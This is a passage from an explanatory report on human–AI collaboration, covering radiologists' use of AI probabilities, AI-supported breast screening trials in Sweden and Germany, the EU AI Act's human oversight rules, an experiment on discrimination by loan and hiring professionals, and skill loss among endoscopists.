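In other cases the errors do not cancel. Giving the AI's prediction too little weight cannot by itself make a decision worse, because the radiologist still moves in the right direction, but double counting can move them in the wrong one. Suppose a scan looks very suspicious, and the AI usually gives such scans at least 60% when the abnormality is present. If it gives this one only 31%, the radiologist should lower their estimate. A radiologist who ignores the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own compares 31% with the usual one in ten and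 raises their estimate. In the experiment, this pattern appeared when the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%. Radiologists gave higher probabilities with the AI than without it, although a correct combination would have lowered them on average.

The researchers also sorted the readings by how double counting should affect them. In about 25% of readings, it should change the reading in the right direction without overshooting, and here the AI reduced the average gap from the specialists' verdict by 9.5 percentage points. In 22%, it should change the reading in the wrong direction, and the gap grew by 4.2 points. In the rest, theory gives no clear prediction, and the gap grew by 3.2 points. Weighted by how common they are, these gains and losses nearly cancel, which explains how a good AI could leave the average unchanged.

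Nobody can observe these errors directly, so Agarwal and colleagues inferred them by comparing three models of how radiologists might update their estimates. They had not registered this comparison in advance. The model with both errors fitted far better than the other two and was the only one to reproduce the harm from uncertain predictions. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), which includes a re-analysis of the same data, also reports that the radiologists gave the AI too little weight. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows theoretically how the overlap between human and AI knowledge can determine whether advice helps or harms people who ignore that overlap.

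Radiologists may weigh an AI differently after using it for a long time. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists in a hospital system that introduced an AI for detecting blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the scans it flagged at first, and 12% by the second year. They may have learned when the tool is right, or started checking it less carefully. Patient mortality did not change, which makes serious harm less likely, but mortality is too coarse a measure to reveal a modest change in accuracy.

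### Giving each case to the AI or to a person

If radiologists combine evidence badly, a hospital could instead give some cases to the AI alone and others to a radiologist alone. Agarwal and colleagues calculated what would happen if a rule used the AI's probability to send each case to the AI, a radiologist or a radiologist with the AI. When the AI gave a probability near zero, radiologists did better with its prediction than without it, but the AI alone did better still. When the AI was uncertain, radiologists did best without its prediction. A radiologist with AI advice was therefore seldom the best choice.

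The right split depends on how costly a missed abnormality is. The researchers priced a radiologist's reading at about $10 per patient. If a missed abnormality cost less than $100, the AI would decide almost every case. If it cost much more, radiologists would be involved in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. That split would reduce the harm from errors and save about half the cost of radiologists' time, compared with having them read every case. If radiologists correctly combined the AI's prediction with their own evidence, many more cases would go to a radiologist working with the AI.

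The calculation covered one abnormality at a time, and no hospital tried the rule. It also assumes that radiologists would behave as they did in the experiment. If they knew they were getting only the cases the AI was unsure about, they might expect harder cases and read them differently.

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2026, first circulated in 2025), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky address this objection by predicting how such rules would perform and then testing them. They switched to a task that amateurs can do. In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could search the web and saw a probability from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that had no web access in this experiment.

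If the AI gives a statement a probability *p* of being true, and its probabilities are reliable, then following it produces the right answer with probability *p* or 1 − *p*, whichever is larger. The researchers compared this with *V*(*p*), the share of such statements that people judged correctly after seeing *p*. The best rule lets the AI decide wherever

max(*p*, 1 − *p*) > *V*(*p*)

At *p* = 50%, the AI is no better than a coin toss, while people were right 62% of the time. Below about 33% and above about 69%, people would have done better by simply following the AI. The first stage gave these figures for different arrangements, some of them measured and some predicted:

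| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People without the AI | 67.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| People see the AI's probability for every statement | 73.5% |
| AI decides the clear cases, people decide the rest without its probability | 74.8% |
| AI decides the clear cases, people decide the rest with its probability | 75.1% |

A second group of participants then worked under five arrangements, and accuracy in each was within 1.6 percentage points of the prediction. Dividing the work produced a little synergy. Showing people the AI's probability on the doubtful cases added almost nothing, although it helped a lot when they had to decide every case themselves.

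Participants learned the right answer after every statement, yet they still gave the AI too little influence. The researchers attribute this almost entirely to participants' overconfidence in their own judgment. Of the statements that participants called definitely false, 29% were true. In radiology, the fault lay instead in the weight given to the AI. Overconfidence needs a different remedy, because praising the AI does little for people who overrate themselves. Participants also put in less effort when the AI's rating was more certain, spending about 40% less time on a statement it rated as certainly true than on one it rated 50% likely to be true.

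The benefit of keeping people involved shrinks as the AI improves. Without running new trials with people, the researchers estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. The best rule would still send a substantial, though much smaller, share of statements to people, but overall accuracy would be barely higher than if the AI decided everything.

An assignment rule also needs the probabilities to stay reliable. If the lender's model predicts that 5% of salaried applicants will default when 10% now do, the rule will keep treating their applications as clear cases, and no officer will see them. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky note that an organisation can recalibrate the AI when conditions change slowly, but it needs recent outcomes to do so.

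### Breast screening in Sweden and Germany

Only three of the pooled experiments divided the work in advance, but breast screening provides evidence on a far larger scale. In many screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram independently, although well over 99% of the women screened do not have cancer. An AI can help decide which mammograms need two readers.

The Swedish MASAI trial tested this in a public screening programme. Its researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or standard double reading. The AI gave each scan a score from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* explains that one radiologist read scans with scores of 1 to 9 and two read those with a score of 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas on the images, according to Lund University, whose researchers led the trial. So a radiologist read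 every scan, and MASAI combined dividing the work with advising the radiologists.

The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it. The detection rate was 29% higher with AI (95% interval 9% to 51%), and false positives did not rise significantly. The number of readings fell by 44.2%, from two per woman to about 1.1, so roughly one scan in nine went to a second radiologist.

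Some of the extra cancers found might never have caused harm, so finding more does not necessarily mean that screening missed fewer. The final analysis, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026), therefore counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of a woman's last screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026).

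This met the trial's aim of showing that AI-supported reading was not appreciably worse. Headlines about a 12% reduction overstate the evidence, because the difference was not statistically significant. The evidence was firmer for sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, which was 73.8% with standard reading, according to epocrates, a medical reference service, and 6.7 percentage points higher with AI support. Specificity, the share of healthy women that screening correctly clears, was 98.5% in both groups.

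*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 screening sites in Germany. Two radiologists still read every scan, and each could choose whether to use AI-supported software. The AI group consisted of women whose scans at least one radiologist had read with it.

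The AI labelled 56.7% of scans as normal, and radiologists using it could see this label before reading them. It also provided a "safety net" for the 1.5% of scans it rated most suspicious. The radiologist first read such a scan without further help. If they judged it normal, the software showed an alert and marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist had to reconsider, much as in cognitive forcing.

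Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077. Doctors later diagnosed cancer in 204 of these women. At least 9% of the alerts were therefore correct, compared with a cancer rate of about 0.6% among all the women screened. The true figure could be higher, since some of the alerts that radiologists rejected may also have been correct. Radiologists in the AI group also found 20 cancers in scans that the AI had labelled normal.

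After statistical adjustment, the cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women in the AI group, 17.6% higher than the 5.7 in the control group. Doctors called back about the same share of women in each group for further tests. The adjustment matters a great deal because PRAIM was not a randomised trial. Some radiologists used the AI software to get through the scans labelled normal, then switched to their usual software for the others. This left more of the likely cancers in the control group and made the AI look worse than it was. The researchers had not expected this and had to change their analysis plan.

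Without adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0, a difference of about 8%, so more than half of the estimated benefit comes from the correction. Eisemann and colleagues tested the method in simulations and with a placebo analysis, which should find no effect if the correction works. The placebo analysis found a difference of 0.8%, but the interval ran from −9.9% to +11.6%, so some bias may remain. Some of the researchers worked for Vara, the company that makes the software. PRAIM shows that this arrangement can work across many sites, but MASAI is better evidence that AI support caused the rise in detection.

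### Why dividing the work succeeded

Breast screening is a narrow task, with the same standard views taken of each breast and one disease to look for. The radiologists reading chest X-rays had to consider many abnormalities and needed the patient's history to tell some of them apart, so a rule that uses only the image loses less in breast screening.

Outcomes are also much better known in cancer screening than for most chest abnormalities, where Agarwal and colleagues had to rely on expert opinion. A biopsy can confirm a suspected cancer, and many missed cancers are found between screening rounds or at the next one. Developers can therefore use real results to set the AI's thresholds, and a programme can check whether those thresholds still work.

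In MASAI, a high score led to the two readings that every woman would normally receive, and a low score still led to one, which limited the damage from a bad score. Because this rule was set in advance, radiologists did not have to work out how far to trust a score to decide who should read the scan. The existing system also had spare capacity, since a second reader adds little to most scans. The lender in the earlier example has only one officer per application, so if its model approved the clear cases, nobody would look at them.

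Division of work may not fully explain MASAI's results. The chest X-ray experiment used a different AI system on a different task, and the radiologists in MASAI also saw the AI's marks. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in the AI-STREAM study in South Korea, where one radiologist reads each mammogram, the detection rate was 13.8% higher with AI advice, so advice can also help in this field. In the ScreenTrustCAD study, an AI replaced one of the two radiologists, a purer form of division, and the radiologist and AI together found about as many cancers as two radiologists did (a ratio of 1.04).

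### Overdiagnosis, new equipment and new software

Overdiagnosis means finding a cancer that would never have troubled the patient, who may then be treated unnecessarily. The concern is greatest for ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts and may never do so. In PRAIM, the detection rate for this condition rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women, which accounts for more than half of the extra cancers. The rise in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, was not statistically significant. Eisemann and colleagues expect to learn more from two to three years of follow-up.

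MASAI is more reassuring. Most of the extra cancers found with AI were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper, takes as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis. However, the published rates imply that the AI group had about 75 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would not have been diagnosed within two years without AI. Some would probably have been found in a later screening round, when they might have been harder to treat, and others perhaps never. Two years of follow-up is too short to show how many belong to each group.

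It is also uncertain how well the results apply elsewhere. MASAI tested one AI product in one Swedish programme. In early 2026 it was the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported results, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. PRAIM covered machines from five manufacturers, but all its sites were in Germany.

A new machine or a different population can cause input shift, which a programme can look for by tracking the share of scans the AI puts in each category. Vara set its thresholds to label about 60% of scans as normal and to trigger the safety net on 1.5%. In PRAIM, the actual shares were 56.7% and 1.5%, close to those targets. But only later diagnoses would show whether the AI was still putting the right scans in each category.

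A software update can change how work is divided even if the scans stay the same. MASAI used version 1.7 of the AI product Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared it with version 2.1 on past scans. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one to 93.5%. Both gave it to about 45% of interval cancers. A hospital that kept MASAI's rule but installed the new version would send a different set of scans to two readers. This may well be an improvement, but the hospital would also need to know how many healthy women now receive the top score.

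Under MASAI's rule, nearly nine scans in ten are read by only one radiologist, and very few of those scans contain a cancer. It is still unclear whether, after several years, radiologists will look less carefully at scans with low scores or become less able to read them without help. A programme could check for this by sending a random sample of low-score scans to a second reader who does not know the score.

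## Europe's human oversight rule, and a test with 1,411 professionals

The screening programmes in Sweden and Germany chose for themselves how to combine radiologists with AI. European lenders and employers will have less freedom, because the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the AI systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess people for loans or jobs. The Act entered into force in August 2024. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) reports that the European Commission expected 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market to fall into this class.

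Most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them in July 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to AI used in sensitive areas such as hiring, credit and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU safety law.

### What the law requires of providers and deployers

The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. If the lender buys its credit model from a software company, the software company is the provider and the lender is the deployer.

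Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias.

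Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system in use, following the provider's instructions. If the deployer has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities. A bank can meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules that EU financial law already imposes.

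Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. Some of this data has to come from deployers. The company that sold the lender its model doesn't see which borrowers repay, so it can hardly detect concept drift unless the lender reports the outcomes.

None of these articles requires a person to approve every decision. A separate law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a lending decision can count as automated if the automated score was decisive, even if a bank employee has the power to make the decision. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation could meet the AI Act's oversight requirements and still be making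 automated decisions under the GDPR. A loan officer who accepts nearly every recommendation may therefore give the lender little legal protection.

The AI Act leaves the practical details to technical standards, which European standards bodies were still drafting in mid-2025. In September 2025 the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, published *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, a practical guide to making oversight effective. The guide expressly avoids interpreting the law. Neither the Act nor the guide specifies how many errors an overseer must catch.

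### How the researchers tested oversight

Lawmakers rely on overseers to stop a biased system from discriminating, and they expect a fair system to lead to fairer decisions. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) tested both expectations in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Most of the researchers work at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service. They asked 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, about half from human resources and half from banking, to choose between applicants.

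The applicants were 528 members of the public whom the researchers recruited in the two countries in February 2023 and gave two tasks. In the first, which stood for a job, they had five minutes to add up as many sets of four small numbers as they could. They managed 61 on average. In the second, which stood for a loan, they received 100 points, worth €4.30, and invested them in a project that turned them into 300. They could then repay the lender from 0 to 300 points, and on average they repaid 108.

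The researchers used these results to train four models, two for hiring and two for lending. Each was a random forest, which combines the verdicts of many simple decision trees, and each predicted whether an applicant would be in the top 30%. The "generic" models used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality. The "fair" models used only the first four. (There was no actual interview. The score came from a questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence.)

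The researchers first tried a more sophisticated method, which adjusts how much weight each past applicant carries in training. It did not satisfactorily prevent discrimination by gender and nationality at the same time, so they removed both from the data. Removing them provides only limited fairness, because other information can act as a substitute for them. If women in the sample earned less than men, for example, a model that rewards high income would still tend to favour men.

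Removing the two characteristics reduced accuracy from 91.7% to 84.5% in lending and from 91.3% to 84.5% in hiring. All these figures look high for models that predict people's arithmetic or generosity from a few personal details. The researchers did not keep a separate group of applicants for a final test, and they warn that the models might be less accurate for new people.

In the summer of 2023, each professional chose one applicant from each of twelve pairs. Of the professionals, 460 decided unaided, 474 saw grades from a fair model, and 477 saw grades from a generic one. Before choosing, they all said which characteristics mattered to them and which type of applicant they preferred. Those with a model then saw its preferences in the same format. For each pair, they saw each applicant's details and overall grade, with plus and minus signs showing how each detail affected the grade.

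The researchers told people using a generic model that it took gender and nationality into account, so relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They told those using a fair model that relying on it ensured they would not discriminate on these grounds.

The payments were small but depended on the applicants' real results. Recruiters received four points per correct sum, minus a wage of 100 points, for one of the applicants they had hired. An applicant who solved 61 sums would have earned the recruiter 144 points, or about €6.20. Bankers received whatever one of their chosen borrowers had repaid. The full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), explains that the researchers used real applicants and payments because professionals might not take invented cases seriously, and because experimental economists object to presenting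 invented cases as real.

### Weak influence from both models

The researchers estimated how an applicant's gender and nationality affected the chance of being chosen when the other characteristics were the same.

| | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 460 | 474 | 477 |
| Gender bias in choices | Against men | None found | Against women |
| Nationality bias in choices | Against Italians | Not reduced | Against Italians |
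| Influence of the AI's grades | – | Weak | Equally weak |

The professionals were no more willing to follow a fair model than a discriminatory one. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), from the Commission's EU Policy Lab, reports the result this way, while the Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024) says that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". The paper supports both statements. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher than the other's, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. A better grade still made an applicant more likely to be chosen after the researchers accounted for the applicant's characteristics.

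Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following the grades, whichever model they had. Instead, those with a model earned no more on average than those without one. Good advice also did not improve the average result of the radiologists who read chest X-rays.

A weak influence was enough to change the direction of gender bias. Without AI, professionals chose women slightly more often than comparable men, although 51% had said they preferred male applicants. They rated gender as the least important characteristic. With the generic models, which strongly favoured men, they discriminated against women instead. A small influence can add up when it favours the same group in every decision.

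The result for nationality was less encouraging, because the fair model did not reduce the advantage that German applicants had even without AI. In their stated preferences, Germans favoured Germans and Italians favoured Italians, but 60% of participants overall preferred Germans. The model took no account of nationality, but participants could see it on the screen and could still act on their own preference.

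The researchers also looked for a less obvious danger, which the economist T. A. Khan had described. An accurate, unbiased AI could help a biased recruiter discriminate more consistently. Suppose a woman would produce work worth 7 and a man work worth 6, and a recruiter prefers men unless the woman is better by at least 2. The AI shows a gap of 1, so the recruiter hires the man. Without the AI, the recruiter might guess 8 for the woman and 5 for the man, and hire the woman because the gap is now 3.

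The experiment found no sign that the fair model gave people's prejudices more influence. Participants' stated preferences influenced their choices about equally with a fair model, a generic model or no model.

### What the experiment can and cannot show

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Averages can hide both, since people may reject advice that conflicts with their preferences and accept advice that fits them. The researchers report that participants followed the generic models more often when the models' preferences matched their own. For an organisation, this is worse than rejecting advice at random, because staff end up following the advice that confirms what they already believed.

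The three groups differed in the messages they received as well as the grades they saw. The message that a fair model prevents discrimination may itself have made people think harder about gender, even if they ignored the grades, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the message from that of the model. The messages also make the experiment a poor guide to systems whose bias nobody has noticed, where overseers would have even less reason to object.

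Participants were more experienced than those in most laboratory studies. Of the professionals, 44% had more than five years' experience, and 55% often used decision-support systems at work. But they were choosing people to do sums or return a few euros, based on six facts about each person. They could not call an applicant, ask a colleague or look at a payslip, all of which might help a real overseer. They also received no reward for being fair, and someone who rejected a generic model's grades on principle could expect to earn less.

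The finding that staff put their company's interests before their own view of fairness comes from interviews and workshops with thirteen of the professionals, not from the experiment. These volunteers saw it as their role to represent their employer and expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. The finding is plausible, and it matters for a law that relies on employees to protect applicants, but thirteen volunteers are too few to show how common the attitude is. The experiment had no employer whose interests could conflict with the participant's own.

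The same volunteers asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI. They were also concerned about the lack of feedback on outcomes, a limitation of most experiments on people and AI. They trusted AI to analyse data but thought people were better at judging "soft" qualities, such as how an applicant comes across in an interview.

### Objections to mandatory oversight

The experiment suggests that human oversight may fail to prevent discrimination. In a 2022 article on government algorithms, Ben Green argued that requiring oversight can also do harm. In his view, people are mostly unable to correct algorithms in the way oversight policies expect, but their presence creates a false sense of security. Agencies can then justify adopting a flawed system because someone is watching it. He proposed requiring agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they use the system.

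The EDPS reports, for example, that IBM's Watson for Oncology sometimes recommended unsafe cancer treatments, and that its providers relied on doctors to notice. Many doctors lacked the time or the understanding of the system to challenge it with confidence.

A second objection is that oversight can shift blame. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that overseers can become scapegoats for the failures of designers and organisations. The anthropologist M. C. Elish calls this role a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. US investigators found that the distraction had impaired her ability to react in time, but also that Uber's system had not done enough to ensure she was paying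 attention. If a company can blame the driver, it has less reason to fix its own part in the failure.

The European Data Protection Supervisor's guide lists twelve mistaken assumptions about oversight. Two concern the technology, including the belief that a system will hand over to a person when a case is unusual. Seven concern how people and systems work together, including the beliefs that a combination works better than either alone and that explanations improve oversight. The pooled experiments generally supported neither belief. The last three are that overseers know what to do, are able to do it and want to prevent harm.

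In many of the guide's examples, organisations gave people formal responsibility and then made it difficult to exercise. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups for different levels of support. Advisers had the authority to change a person's group, but they had heavy workloads, insufficient training and no clear guidance. Some managers also discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

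From 2016 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt system compared welfare recipients' reported incomes with their tax records and generated debt notices when the two differed. Employees were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without a proper review because performance targets rewarded volume over accuracy. Cases like this became known because they went wrong, so they show how oversight fails but not how often.

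Laux and Ruschemeier's main objection is that the AI Act makes only the provider responsible, under Article 14, for enabling awareness of automation bias. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but research also links the bias to workload, training, fatigue and accountability, which the deployer controls. If the lender overloads its officers, the software company can do little about it. Article 26 requires deployers to supply competence and support but does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that it should oblige deployers to address the bias too.

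Awareness of a bias may not reduce it. A provider might try to comply by adding a warning to the manual, but Laux and Ruschemeier think this would fall short because the Act requires oversight to be effective. The experiment gives their doubts some support, since participants with a generic model were explicitly warned that relying on it could lead them to discriminate, and their choices still shifted against women.

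Too much emphasis on automation bias could also make algorithm aversion worse. A provider that fears a fine might design its system to encourage people to reject its output, for instance by displaying doubts about its reliability. The resulting errors would harm the deployer and the applicants. In the experiment, the professionals were already rejecting more advice than was in their financial interest.

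The Act also has an exemption that depends on how people use a system in practice. A provider may decide that its system is not high-risk if, for example, it is not meant to replace or influence an earlier human assessment without proper review. No authority checks the provider's decision in advance. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a system meant only to support a decision may still determine the outcome if people rely on the system too much. The exemption does not cover systems that profile individuals, so most credit scoring will remain high-risk.

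### Proving that oversight failed

Suppose a rejected applicant claims that the loan officer simply followed a biased model. One decision is not enough to prove this, because establishing a psychological bias usually takes many decisions, and repeating them as an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely mainly on experts who examine the conditions in which people worked. These experts could check what information overseers received or the times recorded for each decision. If an officer approved forty recommendations in ten minutes, it would be hard to argue that the officer had reviewed them.

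It can also be hard to say what the right decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss an example from Langer and colleagues, in which a provider says that its hiring system selects every group at a rate at least 80% of the most successful group's. Ten men and ten women apply, and the employer invites four of the men and three of the women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which is below the provider's threshold. The employer may still consider the process fair, and EU courts have traditionally judged discrimination more by context than by statistics.

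In this example, one more invitation to a woman would have made the rates equal, so the gap could easily be due to chance. If the employer invited 400 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women, the ratio would be the same, but chance would be a very unlikely explanation. The employer would then need to find out whether differences in the applicants' qualifications explained the gap. Only someone who reviews the decisions as a group could notice such a gap.

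### What overseers need

The failures in Poland and Australia had identifiable causes, which suggests that better-designed oversight could work. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarises an account by Sterz and colleagues in which an overseer needs four things: the power to change what happens, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, the motivation to do the job properly, and a fit state to do it in, which rules out someone who is exhausted. Under this account, oversight fails if any one is missing, so training the Polish advisers would not have helped those whose managers prohibited changes.

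Overseers also need enough time. Faas and colleagues ran workshops in which twelve people from psychology and computer science oversaw an AI that had graded student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they concentrated on borderline grades or on the kinds of answer the AI was likely to get wrong. The study did not establish which approach caught the most errors, but with so little time per answer, people who are required to check them all may not check any carefully.

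*Keeping an Eye on AI* offers the most detailed plan for creating these conditions. It grew out of a 2025 seminar of researchers in computing, psychology, law and other fields. They define oversight as people deliberately monitoring a system and intervening to reduce its risks, and they judge its effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely or less severe.

According to Gaube and colleagues, monitoring depends on whether the relevant information is available and whether overseers notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, overseers need the authority, skill and willingness to act, and a feasible action to take. For example, an officer with the authority to override a model will seldom do so if each override requires a long written justification and a manager's signature.

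One person can rarely meet all these conditions, so the framework divides oversight into three layers. People in the first layer handle individual cases as they arise. Those in the second, such as developers or analysts, examine the system's results over time and can have it retrained. Compliance staff in the third check that the system meets legal and contractual requirements. People in each layer can pass problems they cannot solve to another layer.

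Gaube and colleagues apply this to a hypothetical hiring system that scores recorded interviews from 0 to 100. The system turns speech into text and evaluates the answers. It makes more transcription errors when the sound is poor, and still more if the applicant's first language is not English, which could unfairly lower the score. A tool warns the hiring manager when a recording has these problems, so the manager can ignore the score and assess the applicant independently. A technician monitors the scores of different groups for changes. Compliance officers decide whether reported problems amount to unfair treatment, and they can stop the system.

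In this arrangement, the hiring manager sees warnings like those in the bird experiment when the score may be wrong. But the researchers realised while filling in their template that two people formally responsible for oversight could each assume the other was dealing with a problem. The organisation would therefore have to define their roles more precisely.

The researchers also filled in the template for air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, which showed that it can expose gaps in a plan. They did not test whether organisations that use it make fewer mistakes, so the framework is a reasoned proposal and not yet proof that oversight can work. They acknowledge that real-time oversight may not be feasible for systems of several interacting AI agents, which may also need safety limits built in beforehand.

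Incentives are harder to provide than an interface or a template. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* advises organisations to give overseers stable working conditions and enough time, and to make sure they do not fear the consequences of an override. This costs money and removes some of the speed for which organisations buy automated systems. A lender that wants its officers to challenge the model could stop counting files per hour and protect officers who override in good faith. It would also have to review their overrides, because some officers may use them to act on their own prejudices.

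Gaudeul and colleagues recommend such reviews, as well as monitoring the decisions that people and AI make together. Article 72, by contrast, concerns the performance of the AI system. In the experiment, professionals who used the fair model still favoured Germans, even though the model did not use nationality. A provider that checked only the model would have missed this. A lender would discover it only by comparing its officers' final decisions for similar applicants of different nationalities.

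*Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues that organisations should assess the effectiveness of human control continuously and rigorously, because ineffective oversight may leave people worse off. The lender could do this by occasionally adding test files with known errors to an officer's queue and counting how many the officer catches. It would also need to add files that the model got right, or officers could pass the test by rejecting everything.

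## Skills that fade when the system does the work

Planting errors in a loan officer's queue can reveal that the officer no longer catches them, but it does little to preserve the skill. An officer must be able to judge a loan without the model in order to correct it, and people keep that ability by judging loans. Once the model assesses most of the loans, the officer loses much of that practice.

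The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Engineers who think human operators are unreliable automate what they can and leave the operators with the rest, which is usually watching the system and taking over when it fails. Operators tend to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, so they need more skill than normal but have had less practice.

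An experienced operator can bring a process to a new operating level with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct repeatedly. After a long period of only monitoring, the expert may perform like the novice, and may not know whether a fault or their own clumsy control is making the readings swing. Knowledge also fades, because people recall most easily what they use often. They learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Bainbridge noted a concern that the first people to supervise automated plants were drawing on years of running them by hand, experience their successors would lack.

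Even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour, according to research Bainbridge cites. Having operators log the readings helps little, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The most reliable systems, which seldom need a person, may therefore need the largest investment in training.

Bainbridge based her argument on examples and other people's studies, and did no tests of her own. Her point about knowledge applies to any work in which people learn from their own decisions, including lending, even though a loan officer does not need a plant operator's reflexes.

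### Polish endoscopists with the AI switched off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma or cancer. AI tools mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination. A meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials found that these tools raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points.

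Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how doctors who regularly use an AI tool perform without it. They used records from four Polish centres that introduced a tool in late 2021 as part of a trial, with equipment that automatically switched the AI on some days and off on others. They compared doctors' performance without AI in roughly the three months before the tool's introduction and the three months after, leaving out the first 100 examinations at each centre while doctors got used to it.

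| | Examinations | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After it arrived, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After it arrived, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The 19 endoscopists had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change, so the doctors seem to have missed mainly less dangerous growths. However, advanced adenomas were too rare for the study to rule out a modest change.

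The third row of the table matters for anyone measuring human augmentation. A centre that compared its results with the AI on and off during the second period would have credited the AI with a gain of 2.9 points. But detection with the AI was 3.1 points lower than the doctors had achieved on their own before it arrived. Either difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some of the benefit reported in randomised trials may similarly come from doctors doing worse without the AI than they used to, though they have not shown this. An organisation can guard against the problem by recording its staff's performance before it introduces a system.

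Skill loss could matter even if doctors and AI together find more cancers, because an unsupervised AI could repeat its own mistakes on a massive scale, according to a reaction from the Science Media Centre (2025). In the Polish centres, doctors using the AI did not find more than they had before it arrived.

### Other explanations for the fall

All four centres adopted the AI within three weeks of one another, and the study had no comparison group of doctors who worked without it throughout. Any other change that winter could therefore look like an effect of AI. The trial's random assignment does not solve this, because it determined only which patients in the second period had the AI on, while the main comparison is between the two periods.

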